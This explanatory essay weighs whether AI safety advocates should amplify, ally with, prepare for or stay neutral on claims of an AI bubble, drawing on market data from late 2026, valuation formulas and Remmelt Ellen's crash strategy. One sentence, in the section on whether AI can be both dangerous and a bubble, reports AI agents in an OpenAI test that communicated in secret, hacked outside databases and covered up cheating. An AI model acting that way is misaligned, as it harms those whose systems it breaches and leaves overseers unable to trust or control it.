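# Should AI Safety Advocates Welcome or Encourage Talk of an AI Bubble?

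## What is the AI bubble claim, and why do AI safety advocates have to take a position on it?

The AI bubble claim is that investors have put more money into artificial intelligence than the industry will earn back, and that the boom will end in a crash. In 2026 the subject spread well beyond financial news. The Los Angeles Times article *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*, published on 3 December, reports that many Americans voted in November with data centres in mind, and that Congress and several state legislatures are now working on rules for AI.

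AI safety advocates work publicly, through research, policy work or protest, to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm. Their dispute with AI companies is about this risk rather than share prices, but the bubble claim still matters to them. A crash would weaken the companies they want to restrain, and many people who call AI a bubble also mean that it is too weak to be dangerous.

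### What a bubble is

In a bubble, the price of an asset climbs well above the value of the income that the asset will produce, usually because buyers expect to sell to someone else at a higher price. Finance has a standard formula for the value of that income. If a share will pay its owner D₁ next year, D₂ the year after and so on, and investors require a yearly return of r, the share is worth

V = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

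If the payments grow at a constant rate g below r, the sum simplifies to V = D₁/(r − g). The bubble is the gap between V and the market price. Nobody knows the future payments, so calling something a bubble is always partly a forecast. Economists still argue over some booms long after they have ended.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a market value of roughly $1.4 trillion at the start of December. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and expect payouts to grow by 5 per cent a year for ever, a company worth that much would have to pay out about $70 billion next year to justify its price. A young company pays nothing at first and has to make up for it later, so this figure is only a guide to scale. If the required return rises to 11 per cent, the company's value drops by a sixth, to about $1.17 trillion, even if the company and its technology stay the same. In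 *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn that higher government bond yields could lower AI valuations in this way, by raising the rate at which investors discount future income.

A bubble can form around a technology that works. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has compared AI with the internet, which attracted "a lot of excess investment" but still changed how people work. Commentators use "crash" for falls of very different sizes, so here it means a fall of about half or more in AI-related share prices together with a sharp cut in new funding.

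### Three claims under one word

People who talk of an AI bubble may be making any of three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the other two.

The valuation claim is that AI companies and their suppliers are priced higher than their future profits will justify. Ruchir Sharma, an investor and author, takes this view in *Foreign Affairs*. As quoted in The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), he expects the damage from a burst bubble to be "severe but not permanent", and expects AI to keep advancing as the speculation fades, as happened in earlier technological revolutions. The best evidence against him is the International Monetary Fund (IMF) finding that the core AI companies had so far been profitable, which eased the pressure on their valuations. Bentzien (2026) reported the finding for Dow Jones in *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität*. Jim Masturzo,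 chief investment officer of Syzygy Asset Management, told the Los Angeles Times that AI valuations are "stretched" but that he does not see a bubble about to burst.

Those profits are weaker evidence than they look, because some of them depend on other AI companies continuing to spend. Chipmakers' earnings, for example, come from their customers' capital spending. In CNBC reporting relayed by UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech’s AI debt more closely*, Dan Taylor of the investment firm Man Group said that shares in Nvidia and other semiconductor makers can recover only if the big technology companies keep spending heavily, whereas those technology companies' own shares would gain if they spent less.

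The financing claim, which starts from that dependence, is that the AI build-out relies on borrowing and linked deals that could fail even if the technology is good. The IMF, its most authoritative proponent, examined 14 publicly disclosed deals struck since 2023 for its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2026. Vamvakidis and Wu, summarising the findings on the IMF's blog, put the totals at about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments.

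A typical deal is circular. A large cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, which also borrows to pay for chips and data centres, sometimes with the investor guaranteeing the loan. In return, the developer promises to buy computing from the investor for years ahead, and the investor can point to those promises as future sales. For example, *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of the biggest buyers of Nvidia's chips, and to provide another $105 billion towards an OpenAI data centre.

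The three IMF totals measure different things, so adding them together is meaningless. The $1.4 trillion is promised business, not cash received or profit. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* reports that the companies that received the investments owe about $320 billion of the $650 billion in debt, and that part of it sits off their balance sheets, where outsiders have trouble seeing it. The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk". If a developer runs into trouble, the investor's stake loses value, the debt becomes harder to recover and the promised orders shrink, all at once. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) quotes Jason Wu of the IMF calling this a "triple whammy". The IMF also found that the money and the promises were concentrated in a handful of recipients.

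The strength of the lenders and investors counts against the financing claim. The IMF judged the investors in these deals generally sound, noted that the big cloud companies still earn well from their older businesses, and did not forecast a crisis. It had been even calmer a year earlier. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then its chief economist, told Reuters that equity was paying for most of the boom and that a correction need not spread through the financial system. Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report, compares that remark with the Fund's new tone. His reassurance is weaker now, because the hyperscalers, the operators of the largest data centres, have gone from less than 1 per cent of investment-grade corporate bonds issued worldwide in 2024 to 10 per cent.

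Borrowing by investors adds to the strain. The IMF's example is the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which in July lost money on concentrated AI positions bought largely with borrowed funds, faced demands for more collateral and had to sell. Its founder's confidence in AI did not protect it from the risks of borrowing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is best known for a 2024 essay arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, was plausible by 2027.

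The capability claim is that AI systems are much weaker than their makers say and will stay so. Critics who call AI "overhyped" usually mean this. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue along these lines in *The AI Con* (2025), which treats much of what companies say about machine intelligence as marketing. The best financial evidence against the claim is what customers pay. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47 per cent more than in the second, according to the share-sale filing figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Growth like that is hard to explain if the product does not work. It is easier to explain if the product works for some tasks and its makers oversell it for others, so revenue is evidence against the strong form of the claim but not against a milder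 one. Sales figures are also little evidence about whether AI systems will stay weak, since that depends on future research.

### The market in early December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A private sale of shares raised another $26 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, several of which sell Anthropic the chips and computing it runs on. The pattern that worried the IMF in October was therefore present in this record offering.

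Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, which implied a value of about $2 trillion. They closed that day at just over $97, as US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By 2 December the company was worth $1.4 trillion, less than the $1.5 trillion at which it listed. (Both figures count shares that employees and others have yet to receive; on the shares already outstanding, the listing value was about $1.1 trillion.) Anthropic may soon qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index, which would put its shares into funds that many ordinary savers hold.

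Both sides of the bubble argument can find support in Anthropic's accounts. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It has also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The full sum equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Sales are growing fast enough to make that figure very different in a year, and the commitments make sense only if that growth continues.

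Much of the computing brings in no direct revenue. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 per cent of that went on serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian market round-up. The rest went on training new models, research and free users.

OpenAI's position is weaker. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and another $40 billion in 2027, according to people familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). This year's figure is about 80 per cent above the company's earlier forecast. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) cites further figures from the *Financial Times*: third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, a third-quarter operating loss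 of about $13.5 billion including pay in shares, and a forecast that revenue will rise from $35 billion this year to about $105 billion next year. These figures are leaks and company projections, not published audited accounts. OpenAI has also given investors more time to commit to a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and two of them told the *Financial Times* that it might have to list its shares at a lower valuation.

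The big technology companies are still building, and Meta alone plans up to $145 billion of capital spending this year. Man Group calculates that capital spending by the four largest builders (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) may exceed the cash their businesses bring in this year and next, which helps to explain why they have turned to the bond market. AI-related borrowers have issued more than $500 billion of debt so far in 2026, according to LSEG data in a 2 December Reuters analysis carried by CNA, *Analysis:AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. Hyperscalers account for $279 billion of that, more than two and a half times what they raised in all of 2025. Estimates vary with which companies count as AI-related. The fund manager PIMCO, drawing on Goldman Sachs data, put this year's likely total at $300 billion to $570 billion once it included chipmakers,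 utilities and data-centre developers.

Since October, investors have begun to charge much more for some of this debt. A bond's spread is the extra yield it pays over a safe benchmark, expressed in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Reuters measured how much spreads had widened over three months for 110 bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033. The figures for groups, and for issuers with several bonds, are medians.

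| Borrower | Rise in spread over three months (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Black Pearl Compute, a data centre leased to Amazon | 61 |
| Data-centre projects as a group | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, leased to CoreWeave | 290 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 |

CoreWeave rents out AI computing, and its unsecured bonds now yield around 17.5 per cent. Lenders price Black Pearl and Helios differently although both are data centres, and a large difference between them is the tenant. Lenders seem to be asking who will pay the rent if growth disappoints. These prices reflect the financing claim and are only weak evidence about whether the models are any good.

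Shares have fallen further than the safer bonds. By the close of one Friday in November, Oracle, Alphabet and certain chipmakers were 25 to 45 per cent below their June highs, according to Man Group, while Apple, which stayed out of the spending race, had gained nearly 20 per cent. These falls are serious, but they are not a crash as defined above, since they are smaller than half and Anthropic raised a record sum during them. Funding has begun to tighten for some companies. CoreWeave, for example, plans to avoid further unsecured borrowing at current yields through 2027.

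### Who the advocates are and what they need from the public

The people who warn of catastrophic harm from AI agree on little beyond the warning, and the bubble question reaches them in different ways.

Policy insiders draft bills, brief legislators and sit on advisory bodies. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored a California bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024, works this way. Insiders need the trust of a fairly small number of officials in more than one party, and enough public concern that legislators can vote for regulation without political harm, but they don't need a mass movement. They also need to be right about things officials can check, such as whether a company will run out of money.

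Researchers measure what AI systems can do or look for ways to control them. METR, for example, is a non-profit that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. Researchers need the public to believe their results, including those that don't fit the current mood. Rising AI share prices give outsiders a reason to take a dangerous-capability finding seriously, though they have no bearing on whether the finding is correct. Falling prices can give outsiders a reason to dismiss it.

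Protest groups need many supporters and a sense of urgency. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems, depends on people who will march, write to representatives and persuade their friends. Many of the people now angry about AI first became concerned about data centres, jobs or electricity bills, and some of them have heard that AI is a bubble. An organiser who meets them at a public meeting will have to respond to that claim.

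The companies have made the question harder to avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published proposals to slow the development of the most advanced models on safety grounds, and Anthropic has delayed training its next models by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay this week that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that developers need to slow down enough to get through the current period safely. Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, so the delay is also news for shareholders. The Hungarian round-up suggested that it might help the share price, since training takes so much of the money. Anyone who calls for slower development is now also commenting on the companies' finances, even if they don't mean to.

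### The four options

Amplifying means deliberately spreading the bubble narrative to slow AI development. Writers outside the safety movement already spread it for their own reasons. Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, co-wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article titled "You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business", and the journalist Brian Merchant has written in *Wired* about signs of a bubble. Safety advocates who favour amplifying assume that a crash would open the way to regulation. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, stated this premise in the title of a 2024 forum post, "An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI".

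Allying means campaigning with critics who hold the capability claim, such as Bender and Hanna, for a law or restraint that both sides want. Matthew Scherer is among the writers who have discussed such a coalition.

Preparing means planning for a crash without promoting the idea or trying to cause one. Advocates who prepare have bills drafted, funding secured and spokespeople ready for a political window, a short period in which previously blocked laws can pass. Ellen's premise also supports preparing, since an advocate who expects a crash to help has reason to be ready for it. The IMF already recommends that finance ministries and regulators make their own preparations by limiting leverage in AI and private credit before any correction comes.

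Staying neutral means taking no public side on whether AI is a bubble. For AI safety advocates, this has been more a habit than a stated policy. The best-known public warning about AI risk is the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It mentions neither markets nor companies, and its signatories included both academic critics of the industry and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

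## Can AI be both dangerous and a bubble?

AI safety advocates who also call AI a bubble will hear that their two messages contradict each other. The accusation runs like this:

- Advocates warn that AI may soon become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.
- Anyone who calls AI a bubble is saying that it is worth far less than investors have paid.
- A technology can be worth far less than investors paid only if it can do far less than they expected.
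- A technology that can do so little cannot cause a catastrophe.

Anyone who accepts all of this has to give up either the claim that AI is dangerous or the claim that it is a bubble. The best-known version of this choice is *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which the journalist Casey Newton published in Platformer in December 2024. It contrasts the belief that AI is "fake and sucks" with evidence that it is "real and dangerous". Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* summarises Newton as holding that the first camp is immune to evidence and the second is basically right. Newton was criticising sceptics rather than safety advocates, but his two camps leave no place for someone who thinks AI is both dangerous and overpriced.

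AI can be both dangerous and a bubble. A powerful technology can be a bad investment, and a weak one can do great harm if people trust it with too much.

### The charge against each of the three claims

The valuation claim is compatible with any degree of danger, because it concerns how much money AI companies will make. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Paul Krugman calls AI a remarkable technology but still believes that AI share prices have been a bubble. His evidence is the ratio of the total value of US shares to national output, which in September was well above its dotcom peak, with AI-related companies making up almost half of the S&P 500 index. He argues that even if AI speeds up growth and shifts income from workers to owners, as optimists expect, this would not justify the prices unless today's leading AI companies capture the profits. He is less sure than he was about the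 housing bubble twenty years ago, because a radically new technology may not follow old patterns. His argument would still hold if AI systems took over much of the economy's work, which could be extremely dangerous even if their makers earned only ordinary profits.

The financing claim is about debts and contracts. After the Nasdaq composite index fell 10 per cent in one week in November, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) interpreted the sell-off as investors' judgment on how companies pay for AI. It argued that the technology can thrive while many of the firms financing it falter. Consistent with this, CoreWeave's notes due in 2031, issued only in April, traded near 72 cents on the dollar on 25 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos*. Buyers at that price doubt that CoreWeave will repay them in full, however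 capable its customers' models are.

Only the capability claim can contradict a warning of catastrophe, depending on the kind of catastrophe and its predicted date. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September after earlier work at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. A danger that close would almost have to come from today's methods or their close successors. Critics who hold the capability claim deny that those methods will ever be that powerful, so they and Coxon cannot both be right.

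Warnings that dangerous AI will arrive later could still be right, because most of the critics' doubts concern large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, points out that many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that play games or study proteins, have little to do with LLMs. Researchers will also look for another approach if the current one stalls, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, expects them to put their full effort into that search only after this happens. Doubts about LLMs therefore don't settle when dangerous AI will arrive.

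Some critics go further and doubt that any method will produce AGI. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) calls the whole idea of achieving AGI suspect because nobody can agree on what intelligence is. That position rules out a takeover by superhuman machines at any date, but not a catastrophe in which companies and governments hand critical decisions to systems that are not intelligent at all. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, made a similar argument in his reply to Newton, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He called the choice between overrated and dangerous a false dichotomy, because a system that is blind to facts can mass-produce propaganda and one that invents things can end up choosing targets for a weapon.

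Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title mocks the habit of quoting a probability of doom, is hostile to most catastrophe claims but similarly concludes that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. Its main example is the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents from an OpenAI test communicated in secret, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating.

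These examples show that calling AI both dangerous and a bubble is not inherently inconsistent, but they are limited help to an advocate who fears losing control of superhuman systems. A badly chosen target or a flood of propaganda is a different kind of serious harm. Some critics see the bubble itself as the danger. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* predicts an AI-driven crisis caused by people overestimating the technology.

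Even if the critics' capability claim and near-term catastrophe from current methods cannot both be true, a person can give some probability to each, as long as the two add up to no more than 100 per cent. Someone can think the critics 75 per cent likely to be right and still fear a 20 per cent chance of disaster. They would contradict themselves only if they asserted both with confidence. Listeners may still find this position confusing, which would hurt the speaker's credibility even though the position is logically consistent.

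### Why share prices do not measure danger

A share price is a forecast of what one company will pay its owners. An AI system's danger depends on what it can do and how well people control it, regardless of who profits from it.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, lists three questions that remain after an investor accepts that the models are useful. They are whether the models are worth trillions of dollars, whether the companies can capture enough of that value, and whether the revenue will arrive as fast as the market expects. Disappointment on any of them can bring prices down. Todd thinks AI software could plausibly earn more than a trillion dollars by 2030, but also that a single year in which revenue failed to double could set off a sell-off.

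Some invented figures illustrate how much the value of AI companies depends on their share of the gains. Suppose that AI produces $3 trillion of value a year and that its makers can pay 20 per cent of that to their shareholders. If investors require a return of 10 per cent and expect growth of 5 per cent, as in the earlier formula, the companies are worth $600 billion ÷ 0.05, or $12 trillion. If competition cuts the makers' share to 5 per cent, the companies are worth only $3 trillion with the same technology, and customers keep the difference. Delaying every payment by two years would also reduce the companies' value by about 17 per cent (a factor of 1/1.1²), even if the technology ends up in the same place.

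Marcus's original case against the industry included the argument, made in 2023, that companies following the same recipe would have no lasting advantage and would fall into price wars. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) says that prices have since fallen, competition has grown and profits remain elusive.

Investors also cannot buy a share in AI as a whole. Anton Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that they can buy only imperfect stand-ins, such as chips, data centres or particular companies, and that many of these are bets on incompatible futures. Some investors are betting that a few countries will become "inference havens", running AI for the rest of the world from huge data centres, as oil states such as the United Arab Emirates hope to do. Others are betting that every country will want its own computing capacity. If one group is right, the other has funded too much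 capacity. Bets on model developers conflict in the same way with bets on "wrapper" companies, which sell products built on someone else's model. Developers that grow into giants will have absorbed the wrappers' features and customers, while wrappers can prosper only if models become a cheap commodity.

As it becomes clear which future is coming, investors who bet on a different one will sell, and their selling can frighten other investors even while AI keeps improving. Leicht accepts that the money might instead move to the winners, in which case there would be no crash.

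Stock prices have failed to reflect important developments in AI before. Nvidia's shares lost more than half their value in 2022, and ChatGPT was released at the end of that year. Leicht gives the example of investors overreacting to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and underreacting to OpenAI's o-series, which showed that models give better answers when they use more computing power on each one.

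Most of the reported causes of the fall in AI stocks in November 2026 also lay outside the models. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, a third below their first trade six days earlier. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes the wider rout to debt, inflation, proposed tariffs and Democratic gains in the midterm elections, which investors expect to bring more regulation. The Mumbai broker JM Financial, in a note reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026), blames the cost of money, the political permission to build and the quality of the financing. By then the US chip index had fallen 40.1 per cent from its peak, while Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion.

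AI share prices can fall because concern about AI is rising, if alarmed voters want strict rules and investors sell because they expect them. A fall in prices is therefore not necessarily reassuring. On 22 November, during the sell-off, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang's company gains from belief in the technology, so his post is weak evidence about AI, but it does show that the warnings continued while the market fell.

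Fear can also push prices up. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, the investor Paul Kedrosky says that people bought Anthropic's shares because it felt like "the last opportunity before things get really bad". The same article quotes the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a "significant chance" that AI could exterminate humanity.

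### Money as an input and as evidence

A crash could still matter to someone estimating when AGI will arrive. Money pays for chips, electricity and researchers, so if funding dried up, the work would slow down even if the methods were sound. A crash could also be evidence about AGI's prospects. Investors have strong reasons to study the technology, and if they leave, an outsider may suspect they have learned something discouraging.

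The cause of the crash determines how much each effect matters. A sharp rise in interest rates would reduce funding but provide no evidence about the models. A new generation of models that barely improved on the last would provide strong evidence, but advocates could get it from the test results and should not count it again when share prices fall. The fall itself adds information mainly when investors know something the public does not, or when nobody is sure why they are selling.

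Advocates who cited soaring investment as a sign that AGI was close cannot then dismiss a collapse in investment as noise.

### How far a crash should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the size of the change. The figures here are illustrative and come from no forecast. Take an advocate who gives a 20 per cent chance that dangerous AI will arrive soon. Suppose that a crash has a 25 per cent chance of happening if dangerous AI is coming soon and a 35 per cent chance if it is not. After a crash, the estimate becomes

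P(soon | crash) = (0.20 × 0.25) ÷ (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.35) = 0.05 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 15%

If no crash comes, the same figures raise the estimate to about 22 per cent.

The result depends on the gap between the two crash probabilities. They are close here because debt, interest rates and bets that cannot all succeed could cause a crash in either case. An advocate who expects a crash to slow the work should lower the 25 per cent, since a crash would prevent some early arrivals, while one who expects alarming systems to provoke strict laws should raise it.

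| Chance of a crash if dangerous AI is coming soon | Chance of a crash if it is not | Estimate after a crash, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 20% |
| 25% | 35% | 15% |
| 20% | 45% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |

To halve the estimate, then, a crash has to be more than twice as likely in a world without near-term danger.

### The case that a crash should change minds

Some people think the gap is that wide. Critics inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety work, argue that the same optimism about AI lies behind both the investment boom and the belief that AGI is near. They say that if the boom collapses, that optimism was probably misplaced and advocates should rethink their position from scratch.

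The argument is stronger than an appeal to the wisdom of markets, because its proponents say that investors were never betting on AGI, only on better office software, coding help and automated customer service. If AI cannot meet even those modest hopes, it is surely nowhere near doing most intellectual work. Similarly, a computer that could not play chess competently would be far from AGI, yet IBM's Deep Blue played superbly in the 1990s and AGI did not follow. So failure at a modest task can be strong evidence that AGI is far off, even though success is weak evidence that it is near.

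These critics also expect advocates to avoid admitting error, perhaps by pushing their predicted dates back year after year or by claiming that AI would have arrived on schedule if safety measures had not slowed it.

The critics' argument is weakest where it infers poor performance from poor profits, since price competition can ruin the sellers of an excellent product. In late 2025 they could say that generative AI had little practical value for businesses, but Anthropic's sales growth since then makes that claim much harder to defend. Their doubts about productivity have held up better. Krugman finds US productivity growth only slightly above its 20-year average. Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’* reports that in November Marcus cited a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers that found limited gains so far. The warning about evasions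 is sound whatever happens to revenue, and an advocate can guard against them by writing down, before any crash, which causes of a crash would count as evidence and how much.

Others in the movement reply that the work does not depend on a high probability of AGI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Defenders of the work say that "unlikely" can still mean a chance of 10 per cent or more, which is enough, for something so important, to justify the efforts of a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year.

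This answer drew two objections. The first is that the survey results are consistent with a 10 per cent chance but don't show that researchers believe that figure, because people attach very different numbers to the word "unlikely". The second is that the money has other uses, such as nuclear disarmament, and that some proposals made in the name of AI safety, such as racing China to build AGI, might increase the danger.

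The defenders are right that a moderate fall in probability need not change the decision. If the benefit of safety work is proportional to the chance of dangerous AI, a drop from 20 to 10 per cent halves the benefit, and work that was worth three times the next best use of the money is still the better choice. The objection about harmful proposals is serious, but it applies just as much at 20 per cent, so a crash would not settle it. The 10 per cent argument is less useful to advocates who have told the public that catastrophe is probable within a few years. They would have a reason to keep working, but they would still have to take back the prediction.

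### Where Gary Marcus stands

Marcus is the best-known critic who doubts current models and also warns about AI. In his reply to Newton, he said that scaling up LLMs will not produce AGI, that the business model is doubtful, and that the tools are already powerful enough that their unreliability makes them dangerous. He expects new ideas to lead to AGI eventually.

He has held this view through 2026. On 5 October Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported his view that AI will cost lives and that self-regulation and the White House safety framework are not enough. On 13 November he wrote that the falls in Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave shares looked to him like a bubble popping. He conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected and that he could be wrong about the timing again. His argument now relies heavily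 on finance. He allows that the models may be improving but, echoing Todd's question about speed, doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

Marcus (2026) disagrees with many safety advocates about extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he credits Coxon with revealing what people inside the companies believe, but rejects the idea that humans will be extinct by 2030. He thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually, but says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how it would wipe out the whole species. He also blames a decade of "Doomer" talk for making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

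An advocate who expects catastrophe by 2030 can therefore share Marcus's doubts about the companies' finances but not his doubts about their models. They can still agree on the need to act early. In 2024 Marcus said he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from LLMs but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He thought even a 5 per cent chance that he was wrong was reason to start work on a global treaty immediately, since treaties tend to take a decade.

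## Would a crash help the cause of AI safety?

Like Marcus, Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp is concerned with timing. He argues that advocates will struggle to restrict AI companies while those companies are rich and admired, and should be ready to act when the money runs short. Benjamin Todd, by contrast, writing in 2024, expected a crash to make new policy harder to pass for some years, because AI would no longer seem urgent.

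### Ellen's argument

In three posts collected as *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025) on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Ellen argues that for a short time after a crash, groups that could not beat the AI companies before can win. Once investors stop funding the companies, he expects executives to be distracted and have less money for influence, and politicians to have less reason to listen to them. He also expects journalists to turn on companies they used to celebrate, and the public to get angry about the wasted money and the harm.

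Most of these groups, including artists, environmentalists, exploited workers, whistleblowers and people fighting deepfakes, come from outside AI safety and have their own grievances against AI companies. Ellen wants them to demand enforcement of existing laws and to campaign for new ones, including limits on computing power, bans on scraping data, worker protections and product liability. He hopes these rules together would make it hard to develop general-purpose models commercially. The plan would then reduce the risk of extinction without anyone having to persuade the public that the risk is real.

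He concedes that after a crash the public would doubt that AGI is possible, which would make laws aimed specifically at AGI harder to pass. Ellen (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, adds that people would ridicule advocates for talking about powerful AI at all.

Some advocates hope instead for a "warning shot", an AI accident or near miss that frightens governments into acting. Ellen would rather not wait for one. It is hard to prepare for because nobody knows when it will come or what form it will take. An accident bad enough to convince people would also mean that models were already close to having enormous effects. An industry with AI that capable could still find money and political support for versions it called safer. Governments also don't reliably act after a disaster. Ellen's example is research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, which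 has continued even though it may already have caused a catastrophe. Above all, he doesn't want to wait until many people might die.

Ellen does not think the AI safety movement can lead this campaign. Many of its best-placed people work inside institutions, an approach he already considered a failure in April 2025. By then OpenAI had closed its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. The United States was also dismantling its AI Safety Institute, and Britain had renamed its own the AI Security Institute. He also thinks the movement has no training in civil disobedience and too few people who can broker agreement between groups that usually oppose each other.

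Ellen's answer is to fund a counter-movement outside AI safety, including groups that already resist AI. Their ideologies vary widely, which he sees as an advantage because it might prevent a left–right split like the one over climate change. He wants funders to give early and without conditions, since many organisers distrust a movement with ties to technology wealth. He says one organisation cut off contact after a fund cancelled a grant it had promised.

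In the most popular reply to Ellen's April 2025 post, Seth Herd complained that it did not explain how anyone would use a crash. Ellen answered that organisers who had led one of the largest grassroots movements in recent history would have a plan ready to publish in about a month. In November 2025 his sequence still had only three posts, and the organisers' plan was not among them. He had argued that an opportunity might come but had not explained how to use it to pass a law.

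Ellen has revised his odds of a crash several times. In one forecast, he gave a 70 per cent chance that by August 2029 AI investment and AI share prices would both fall sharply and stay low for at least three months. He argues that preparing for a crash makes sense even for someone who thinks one very unlikely, because there could be so much to gain in the aftermath.

### Who would survive a crash

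Ellen's argument starts from the claim that a crash would weaken the companies. Another commenter, Knight Lee, replied that larger firms wanting an AI team would buy those that failed. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft might absorb it, and people would keep using whichever AI brand was then most popular. Mitchell Porter similarly pointed out that Google can pay for its own AI, Microsoft and Amazon have the means to rescue OpenAI and Anthropic, and xAI has Elon Musk. China's AI developers are either large technology companies or backed by them.

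Ellen agreed that OpenAI would probably shrink or be sold, but argued that the failure of one leading company would spread because the whole industry depends on investors believing a story about future returns. Lee accepted that this could happen and put the chance of a cascading crash at 25 per cent.

The market in late 2026 supports both of them. Lenders have punished CoreWeave far more than Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, as they would if they expected the largest firms to survive. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama* (2026), still likes the hyperscalers because they already own many data centres and can benefit if others stop building. Yet the sell-off spread to Nvidia, which fell 14 per cent on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's first trades, despite strong results that week.

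If Lee and Porter are right, a crash would leave advocates facing fewer but larger opponents, whose political influence predates the AI boom and does not depend on it. A company that bought OpenAI's or Anthropic's models might also care less about safety than the seller did, and it would have no duty to adopt the seller's proposals for slower development.

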